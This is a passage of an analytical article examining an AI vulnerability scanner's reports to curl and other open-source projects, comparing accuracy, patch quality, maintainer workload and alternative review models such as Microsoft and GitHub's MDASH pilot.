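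He turned each of the 45 reports into a public issue on GitHub. curl had recently begun handling low- and medium-severity reports in the open, and it labels each new one as awaiting assessment. The maintainers then either confirm a vulnerability and give it a severity, or decide that the report describes at most an ordinary bug. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) invites outsiders to comment and says a convincing argument can reopen a decision. Anyone who doubts curl's verdict on a finding can therefore check it against the report, which isn't possible with the 97 findings in Anthropic's test.

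By 18 November curl had reached an initial verdict on all 45. The table compares the results with those of the Mythos scan in May.

| curl's verdict | Mythos scan, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 (20%) | 5 (11.1%) |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 1 (20%) | 36 (80%) |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 (60%) | 4 (8.9%) |
| Total claimed as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

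All five confirmed vulnerabilities were low severity, including the one that the scanner had rated medium. Three of the four failures were not bugs. The other failed report recommended that curl replace correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report described.

The scanner was right in 41 of 45 cases (91.1%) if the aim is to find real mistakes in the code, but in one case out of nine if the aim is to find vulnerabilities, as promised in the email's subject line. Most of the 41 would probably count as true positives under the definition on Anthropic's dashboard, which includes bugs outside a project's threat model. If all of them did, the scanner would have met Anthropic's expectation of over 90%.

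The second figure is not far above the 5% of 2025, but the rejected reports are very different. Many of those in 2025 described problems that didn't exist, while nine out of ten in November 2026 still pointed to something wrong in the code. Stenberg likewise considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call their findings vulnerabilities.

Eighty percent of OSS Scanner's vulnerability reports to curl turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of those curl had received from other reporters earlier in 2026. The share of its reports that were correct was also below the year's average. Many of the other reporters use AI too, so using a language model can't fully explain the difference. One possible explanation is that people choose which of a model's findings to submit, while a service without human review skips that step.

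The comparison is not entirely fair to OSS Scanner, because curl had made its standards stricter. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes a type of report that had become common, in which an AI model combines curl's many options in a way that no real program is likely to, and something unexpected happens. In other cases the unexpected behaviour happens every time, so any developer who caused it would notice at once. Stenberg had decided to reject more of these reports, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities a year earlier, though his post doesn't estimate how many.

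curl has a practical reason to be strict. Once it confirms a vulnerability, it can't quietly leave it out of the public record, because the CVE programme has an appeals process and somebody else could get a number assigned. Each number then obliges companies that use curl to check whether they are affected. If the flaw could never harm anyone, all of that work is wasted.

### Ratings at the bottom of the scale

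The scanner rated none of its curl findings high or critical, and the curl project lowered only one of the five ratings it had reason to compare, so the ratings were not inflated in the usual sense. The disagreement was about the boundary between a low-severity vulnerability and an ordinary bug.

In September, Aisle sent curl 160 bugs that it had come across while looking for vulnerabilities, and stated that they were not vulnerabilities. Many came with patches. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 25, 2026* wrote that most were legitimate and that the developers were choosing which ones to fix and in what order. By contrast, the bugs that OSS Scanner labelled as vulnerabilities needed a security assessment first.

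Anthropic could therefore make its reports more welcome by labelling more of the same findings as ordinary bugs, a category the scanner already used for 23 findings in curl. Maintainers can also try to set the threshold through their guidance, for instance by telling the scanner to treat a bug as ordinary unless a plausible program could trigger it. But the five findings that curl confirmed were also rated low or medium, and with a stricter threshold the scanner might have labelled some of those as ordinary bugs.

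Stenberg also complains that AI reports are excessively long, however simple the bug, and says that people still write much better ones in this respect. Length makes a report's mistakes harder to spot, though it doesn't make the report less accurate.

### The proposed patches

Many of the 45 reports came with a patch. In Stenberg's experience, a few of the patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often somebody had to work through the report and write the fix. He doesn't say how many patches curl used, so there is no success rate to compare with the 91.1%.

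It makes sense that the patches are weaker than the diagnoses. To show that a bug exists, the model needs only one input that triggers it. A good patch has to work for every input, fit the way the project writes its code and leave existing behaviour unchanged. The maintainers also have to decide what the correct behaviour is, which may not be written down.

The report that had its problem backwards shows the danger of applying patches automatically. Checking that the reproducer no longer works might not have caught the mistake, because the model was testing for the wrong behaviour. Apache had its patches reviewed separately before passing them on, but with OSS Scanner the maintainer has to review them.

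Researchers also notice incomplete fixes quickly now. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, they use AI to look for anything the fixes missed and for similar mistakes nearby. A patch that repairs only the reported line may therefore lead to another report within days. As of 18 November, curl had not yet dealt with eleven of the bugs OSS Scanner had found.

### Why curl's results differ from the test's

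Anthropic's reviewers rejected one of 97 findings as invalid, while curl's maintainers accepted only five of 45 as vulnerabilities. Both results can be correct because the samples differ in at least three ways.

Overrating severity matters more for low-severity findings. If reviewers downgrade a high-severity finding to medium, it is still a vulnerability and counts as a success, but if a maintainer downgrades a low-severity finding by one step, it is no longer a vulnerability. In the May figures, about 28% of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical were real but less serious than their ratings. If the scanner overrated low-severity findings just as often, more than a quarter of them would be ordinary bugs for that reason alone.

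The second difference is how thoroughly others had already searched the code. A scanner's reports become less accurate as a project improves, even if the scanner stays the same. Suppose it flags 90% of the vulnerabilities it looks at and wrongly flags 1% of harmless code. These figures are invented, but the effect is general:

| | Little-tested project | Heavily tested project |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious places in the code | 1,000 | 1,000 |
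| Of these, real vulnerabilities | 100 | 10 |
| Vulnerabilities flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Harmless places flagged | 9 | about 10 |
| Share of reports that are right | 91% | 48% |

curl belongs in the right-hand column. Fuzzers have tested it for years, and it has had several paid audits. In the months before the May scan, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. The October release alone removed 22 vulnerabilities, among them the serious one that Anthropic had reported. OSS Scanner's first bundle could contain only what was left after all this. Since curl had published just three high-severity flaws in nearly six years, the lack of another one in November says little about what the scanner can find elsewhere.

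However, some of what remained was real and not trivial. By 14 November, curl had 18 vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and at most five came from the 45 reports. Other people were still finding flaws in the same code, although they may have reported some of them before the scan.

The third difference is who judged the findings. Anthropic's testers applied a common standard to findings from 48 projects, while curl's maintainers know how people use their software and have to deal with the consequences of calling something a vulnerability. The maintainers' verdict is more relevant to a project considering whether to enrol. But they are a single team with unusually strict rules, and a project that gets fewer reports might welcome the same 45 reports.

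curl appears to be the only enrolled project that had published a full tally by early December, although many others had applied. Its application was number 1,191 in Anthropic's repository, where GitHub numbers pull requests and issues in a single sequence. A less thoroughly searched project would be a useful comparison, especially if it received high-severity findings and published its verdicts as curl did. Nor is it known whether Mythos produced curl's reports, since Stenberg doesn't believe that Anthropic has said which model it uses.

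Later scans of curl should turn up fewer old bugs, but perhaps also fewer worthwhile ones. Stenberg joined willingly and says that bug reports help improve curl, but he called the severity of the first batch "trivial". He thinks it reasonable for the project to reconsider taking part if the next reports are similar.

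## Who checks and fixes what the scanner finds

curl's maintainers needed thirteen days to reach a first verdict on their 45 reports, and they still had eleven of the bugs to deal with afterwards. OSS Scanner had done the searching for free, but everything that followed was the maintainers' job, as it is for every project that enrols.

### From report to release

CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*, a handbook from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the basic steps: finding a vulnerability, patching the code or changing its settings, distributing the patch and deploying it. OSS Scanner does the first step and sometimes starts the second. The maintainers' work involves many smaller tasks, and Anthropic's reproducers and candidate patches help with some much more than others.

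| Job | Help from a reproducer | Help from a candidate patch |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the bug exists | Large | Small, since it shows which code the model suspects |
| Decide whether it is a vulnerability | Small | None |
| Rate its severity | Some, since it shows how the program fails | None |
| Find duplicates | Some | Some, if two patches change the same lines |
| Write the fix | Some, since it shows whether the symptom is gone | Large if the patch is sound |
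| Test the fix | Some, since it can become a permanent test | None |
| Release a new version and publish an advisory | Some, since it helps identify affected versions | None |
| Get users to update | None | None |

A reproducer saves the most time at the start, when a maintainer is confirming the flaw. Anthropic's entry for the libass flaw gives the function and line where the program reads outside its memory, and a maintainer with the malformed subtitle file can confirm this in minutes. But a program doesn't always fail at the place that needs fixing. Anthropic lists a critical flaw in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, under a title that points to a line in the memory-checking tool that caught it, so someone still has to trace the failure back to the mistake in FreeRDP's own code.

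Maintainers have to read the report closely to decide whether the bug falls within the project's threat model. A maintainer of ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, estimated that reading and understanding a typical security report takes 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). If all 70 were reports and took as long to read as ImageMagick's, at 30 to 60 minutes each, reading them would take 35 to 70 hours a month.

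Many of those reports describe the same bugs. In May 2026, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. A reproducer can help maintainers identify duplicates. Once they have a fix for one report, they can apply it and run the reproducer from another. If that reproducer no longer works, the two reports probably describe the same bug. Anthropic can remove duplicates among its own findings, but it can't see other people's private reports to a project, so the maintainers have to make this comparison themselves.

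A candidate patch is most valuable if maintainers can use it almost unchanged, which curl's developers could seldom do. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, of the password manager company 1Password, tested AI patches more systematically in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated vulnerabilities, varying the amount of feedback and the accuracy of the instructions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behavior.

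Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths through the code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Some patches also subtly changed the program's behaviour. Mierczuk and colleagues chose difficult flaws, so the models would probably do better on a simple one, such as a missing length check. Mythos, which the researchers didn't test, might also do better.

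Once the fix works, a project that supports several older versions has to adapt it to each of them, because the surrounding code may differ. The maintainers then run their tests on every operating system they support, build the release and decide what to tell users.

Users often don't bother to update without a good reason, and CERT/CC warns that they are far less likely to install a fix if the release notes don't mention the vulnerability. But attackers can also use an advisory to learn where to look, and Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits for about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council. Users remain exposed until they update, and OSS Scanner does nothing to shorten that period.

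### VulnCheck's criticism

Maintainers were struggling to keep up with bug reports before Anthropic announced Mythos. In March, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three a week and a less popular one about one a month. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes some projects getting hundreds at once by then. Robinson said many of the people sending them couldn't answer maintainers' follow-up questions.

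VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, argues that Anthropic has made this imbalance worse. Its researcher Patrick Garrity went through Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
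| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate of another Anthropic finding | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Only 15 more findings had been fixed since VulnCheck's review in September, while Anthropic's models had produced nearly 12,000 new candidates. VulnCheck concludes that fixes have stalled and that OSS Scanner shifts the checking to the maintainers Project Glasswing was supposed to help.

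The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of all 37,966 candidates, but that percentage is misleading because maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. Anthropic had reported 5,083 of the findings in the table, and 4.3% of those were marked as fixed, which is still a low share.

VulnCheck also doubts that the findings matter much to attackers. It attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knows of attacks on only two of them. One is a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that lets outsiders read a site's database without logging in. Attackers may have little use for most of these flaws, but maintainers may also have fixed them in time, so the small number of attacks is weak evidence of how important the flaws are.

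KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that VulnCheck ends its review with an advertisement for its own products, and that the ledger covers only open-source software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco used Mythos on their own products through Glasswing, and outsiders can't see what they fixed. The ledger is therefore a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole, though it does cover the open-source maintainers VulnCheck is worried about.

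### Why Anthropic counts 629 fixes

Anthropic's dashboard, updated on the same day as the ledger, lists 629 findings as patched upstream, nearly three times VulnCheck's count of 217. Both figures seem to cover the same set of reports, because VulnCheck's fixed and reported findings add up to 5,083, only four fewer than the 5,087 that Anthropic says it has reported. If so, about 412 findings that already have a patch are still listed in the ledger as only reported.

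Anthropic doesn't explain why the ledger marks fewer findings as fixed than the dashboard counts as patched. It may mark a finding as fixed in the ledger only when it publishes the details. In September, Garrity could see that the 202 findings then marked as fixed came from 113 projects, and the ledger names a project only after the disclosure window has closed. This fits the explanation, but Anthropic would have to be slow to publish, because between the late-August update and 2 November the number of patched findings on the dashboard rose by 208, from 421 to 629, while the number marked as fixed in the ledger rose by only 15. Alternatively, Anthropic may not have updated many of the entries.

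The two totals can't be fully reconciled, but 629 is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have fixed. VulnCheck's own research supports a figure well above 217, because it found more than twice as many CVEs for Anthropic's discoveries. The claim that maintainers fixed only 15 flaws in two months is almost certainly wrong. But the higher total doesn't refute the main criticism, because about seven out of eight reported findings still had no known patch.

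Anthropic had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine's questions about the review when Poireault's article appeared. On its dashboard, it gives a general answer, calling patches a "lagging indicator" because they take a long time to create. But SecurityWeek reports that in May, when there were far fewer patches, Anthropic conceded that the number reflected a "genuine problem" because its reports were adding work for people who already had too much to do.

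The delay explains part of the gap, since most of the reports went out after May and some are only weeks old. But Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, 967 would still be unpatched more than five months later, minus any that Anthropic has since withdrawn or removed as duplicates. Serious bugs took about two weeks to fix on average in the spring, so many of these reports must either be waiting for someone to start work on them or describe bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

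A second reply, specific to OSS Scanner, is that projects join voluntarily. A team that asked for unreviewed findings and can stop them at any time has less reason to complain than one that received them without asking. This is a good defence of the service, but it answers only part of VulnCheck's criticism. Anthropic sent thousands of unreviewed reports before the service existed, and it no longer says that maintainers had requested all of them. Consenting also doesn't give a team more time to handle the findings, and a maintainer may not know how much work a bundle involves until it arrives.

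### Codename MDASH

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried the opposite approach in a pilot called Codename MDASH, in which people checked the findings and worked out fixes before contacting the maintainers. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) presents the results and argues the point made in its title.

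Microsoft's MAI Cyber model first scanned the code, and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicate reports. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then confirmed by hand that the remaining findings were real and drafted a specific fix for each. The maintainers received a private report only after these steps. The manual checks took about two days per project on average.

The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. All had received money from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, and software connected to them is downloaded over 20 billion times a month. 商傳媒 reports that by 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and included 14 of the fixes in an official release. The ImageMagick maintainer said the verified reports with suggested fixes were much faster to handle.

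| | OSS Scanner | Codename MDASH |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the findings first | Other AI agents | GitHub and Microsoft researchers |
| Who is the first person to confirm a flaw | A maintainer | A Microsoft researcher |
| Who drafts the fix | Claude, for some reports | The researchers |
| When maintainers get the report | Soon after the scan | After about two days of manual checks per project |
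| Which projects take part | Established projects that apply and qualify | Six projects with funding from GitHub |
| What may be lost | Maintainers' time, on wrong or trivial reports | Real flaws that the reviewers reject or never reach |

The share of fixed flaws is 56% for MDASH and 12% for Anthropic's reports, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Anthropic's dashboard describes a finding as patched once the maintainers have released a fix. By that standard, MDASH had reached 14%. However, the dashboard's glossary counts a patch that has "landed", which could mean that it is in the project's code but not yet in a release. In that case, Anthropic's 12% should be compared with MDASH's 56%.

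The projects also differ. Anthropic had sent its 5,087 reports to 680 projects, and some of their maintainers never answered. MDASH worked with six funded projects whose maintainers had agreed to take part, or at least were in regular contact with GitHub through its fund. Those maintainers would probably have fixed more of Anthropic's reports than average. The pilot is good evidence that maintainers like checked reports with fixes, but weaker evidence of how much those fixes speed up repairs.

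KIberblick, where Cornelißen publishes, reports a similar result from its own small scanning service, KIberschutz. The service sent 120 checked findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick attributes this to checking the findings before sending them, not to the model. It has an interest in that conclusion, and each project received only eight findings on average, which is far less work for a team than a bundle of 45 or 74 reports.

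The MDASH approach is harder to expand. If the seven researchers spent two days on one project at a time, they would need 1,360 working days, or more than five years, to cover 680 projects. To finish in one year, Microsoft would need five or six teams of that size, or about 40 people. It could afford them, but the projects' code would change in the meantime and need new scans. OSS Scanner doesn't wait for a reviewer, so it can send a report as soon as the model has finished, however many projects enrol.

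MDASH's researchers also rejected most of their raw findings. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, so no more than about one in twenty led to a report. Most of the others may have been duplicates and false alarms, but such strict selection can also remove real flaws. Reviewers from outside a project don't always know which features its users rely on. If outside reviewers had passed on only the vulnerabilities OSS Scanner found in curl, the project would have saved time on the 36 ordinary bugs but would not have learned of them.

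A Netty maintainer in the pilot said the bottleneck had shifted from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them, which depended on the maintainers' limited time. MDASH takes over some of that work by drafting fixes, while Anthropic's reviewed route mainly takes over the checking. But 41 of the 55 MDASH fixes had not reached an official release by mid-November. The maintainers still had to approve, test and publish them, which outside researchers cannot do for them.

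### Money, coalitions and automatic patches

Anthropic's main contribution to fixing vulnerabilities is the Defender Advantage Fund, which it announced on 21 August with $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Anthropic wants recipients to patch current vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy, or pursue designs that rule out whole classes of attack. An example of such a design change is rewriting a file reader in a language that prevents most memory errors.

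The fund began with a small number of large pilot grants, and Anthropic promised details of the first recipients within weeks. The fund's clearest result so far is OSS Scanner, whose scans it pays for. Some of the money for securing open source is therefore producing more reports for maintainers to check. There appears to be no public count of the patches the fund has paid for.

TNW points out that credits don't replace maintainers. A capable engineer can use credits to draft patches, write tests or sort reports, but a project without one gains little because nobody can judge what the model produces. Anthropic had also given $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations through Glasswing, about a ninth of the value of the credits. Cash is more useful to a project that lacks people because it can pay for their time.

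Anthropic also supports two attempts to coordinate repairs. At the end of June, the Linux Foundation announced Akrites, one of at least five industry initiatives that appeared within about two months. The US government followed in July with Gold Eagle, which is meant to create a central clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The Treasury, the Department of Defense and the national cybersecurity agency CISA are supposed to take part, along with private companies.

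A clearinghouse could spare maintainers the job of sorting duplicate reports. If Anthropic, Google and a dozen independent researchers all sent their findings there, its staff could combine reports of the same flaw and pass on just one. They could also direct help to the flaws that affect the most users. But the clearinghouse would hold a large collection of unfixed flaws, which would make it a far better target for attackers than any single project's mailbox.

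In September Poireault still described the clearinghouse as something the government would build. Neither Gold Eagle nor Akrites appears to have published a count of completed fixes. Volunteers and companies both need such help. Quincy Castro, head of security at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used advanced AI models to find vulnerabilities but were not equipped to fix them.

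Google is trying to automate repairs and has connected CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, to OSS-Fuzz. When a fuzzer makes a program crash, CodeMender examines the crash and the source code, explores several possible causes at once and writes a patch. It then tests whether the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the same input and still does what it did before, according to issue #340 of the security newsletter tl;dr sec.

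Projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz receive these patches without changing anything, unless their rules forbid AI contributions. During the beta, Google's engineers review every patch before submitting it. So far CodeMender handles only memory errors in C and C++, where most such errors occur. It couldn't fix a login bypass in Rocket.Chat or a faulty shell script, for example.

CodeMender starts with a crash, which shows that the bug exists, although a maintainer may still decide that it is harmless. The engineers' review also guards against the kinds of bad patch that Mierczuk and colleagues found. But Google can send patches only as fast as its engineers can read them, which is the same limit Anthropic has run into. tl;dr sec doesn't report how many patches projects have received or accepted, so it is too early to tell how much work CodeMender saves.

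### Projects without enough people

An unreviewed bundle of reports could be a serious burden for a library with a single volunteer. Suppose she has four hours a week for the project and receives 45 reports, the same number curl received. If each takes 30 minutes to an hour to read, she would need about six to eleven weeks to get through them, during which she would fix nothing and review no one else's contributions. If one of the reports described a serious flaw, she might not get to it until the end.

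A maintainer with little time could reasonably use OSS Scanner by sorting the bundle of findings by Claude's severity ratings, reading only the top few, and then pausing the service. But this relies on ratings that maintainers have often disagreed with.

The reviewed route suits her better because an outside firm has already checked each report. Anthropic also says its teams consider how many reports maintainers already have before contacting them. She doesn't need to enrol, write a Dockerfile or agree to OSS Scanner's terms.

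However, these reports may take a long time to arrive, and she still has to fix each flaw herself. The shorter deadlines from January 2027 will give her less time.

Help from a company that depends on the library would make more difference than either route. The company could lend her an engineer for a week to check reports, adapt patches and prepare a release. A foundation can do some of this work for many projects at once, as Apache's security staff did when they sorted the results of its August scans.
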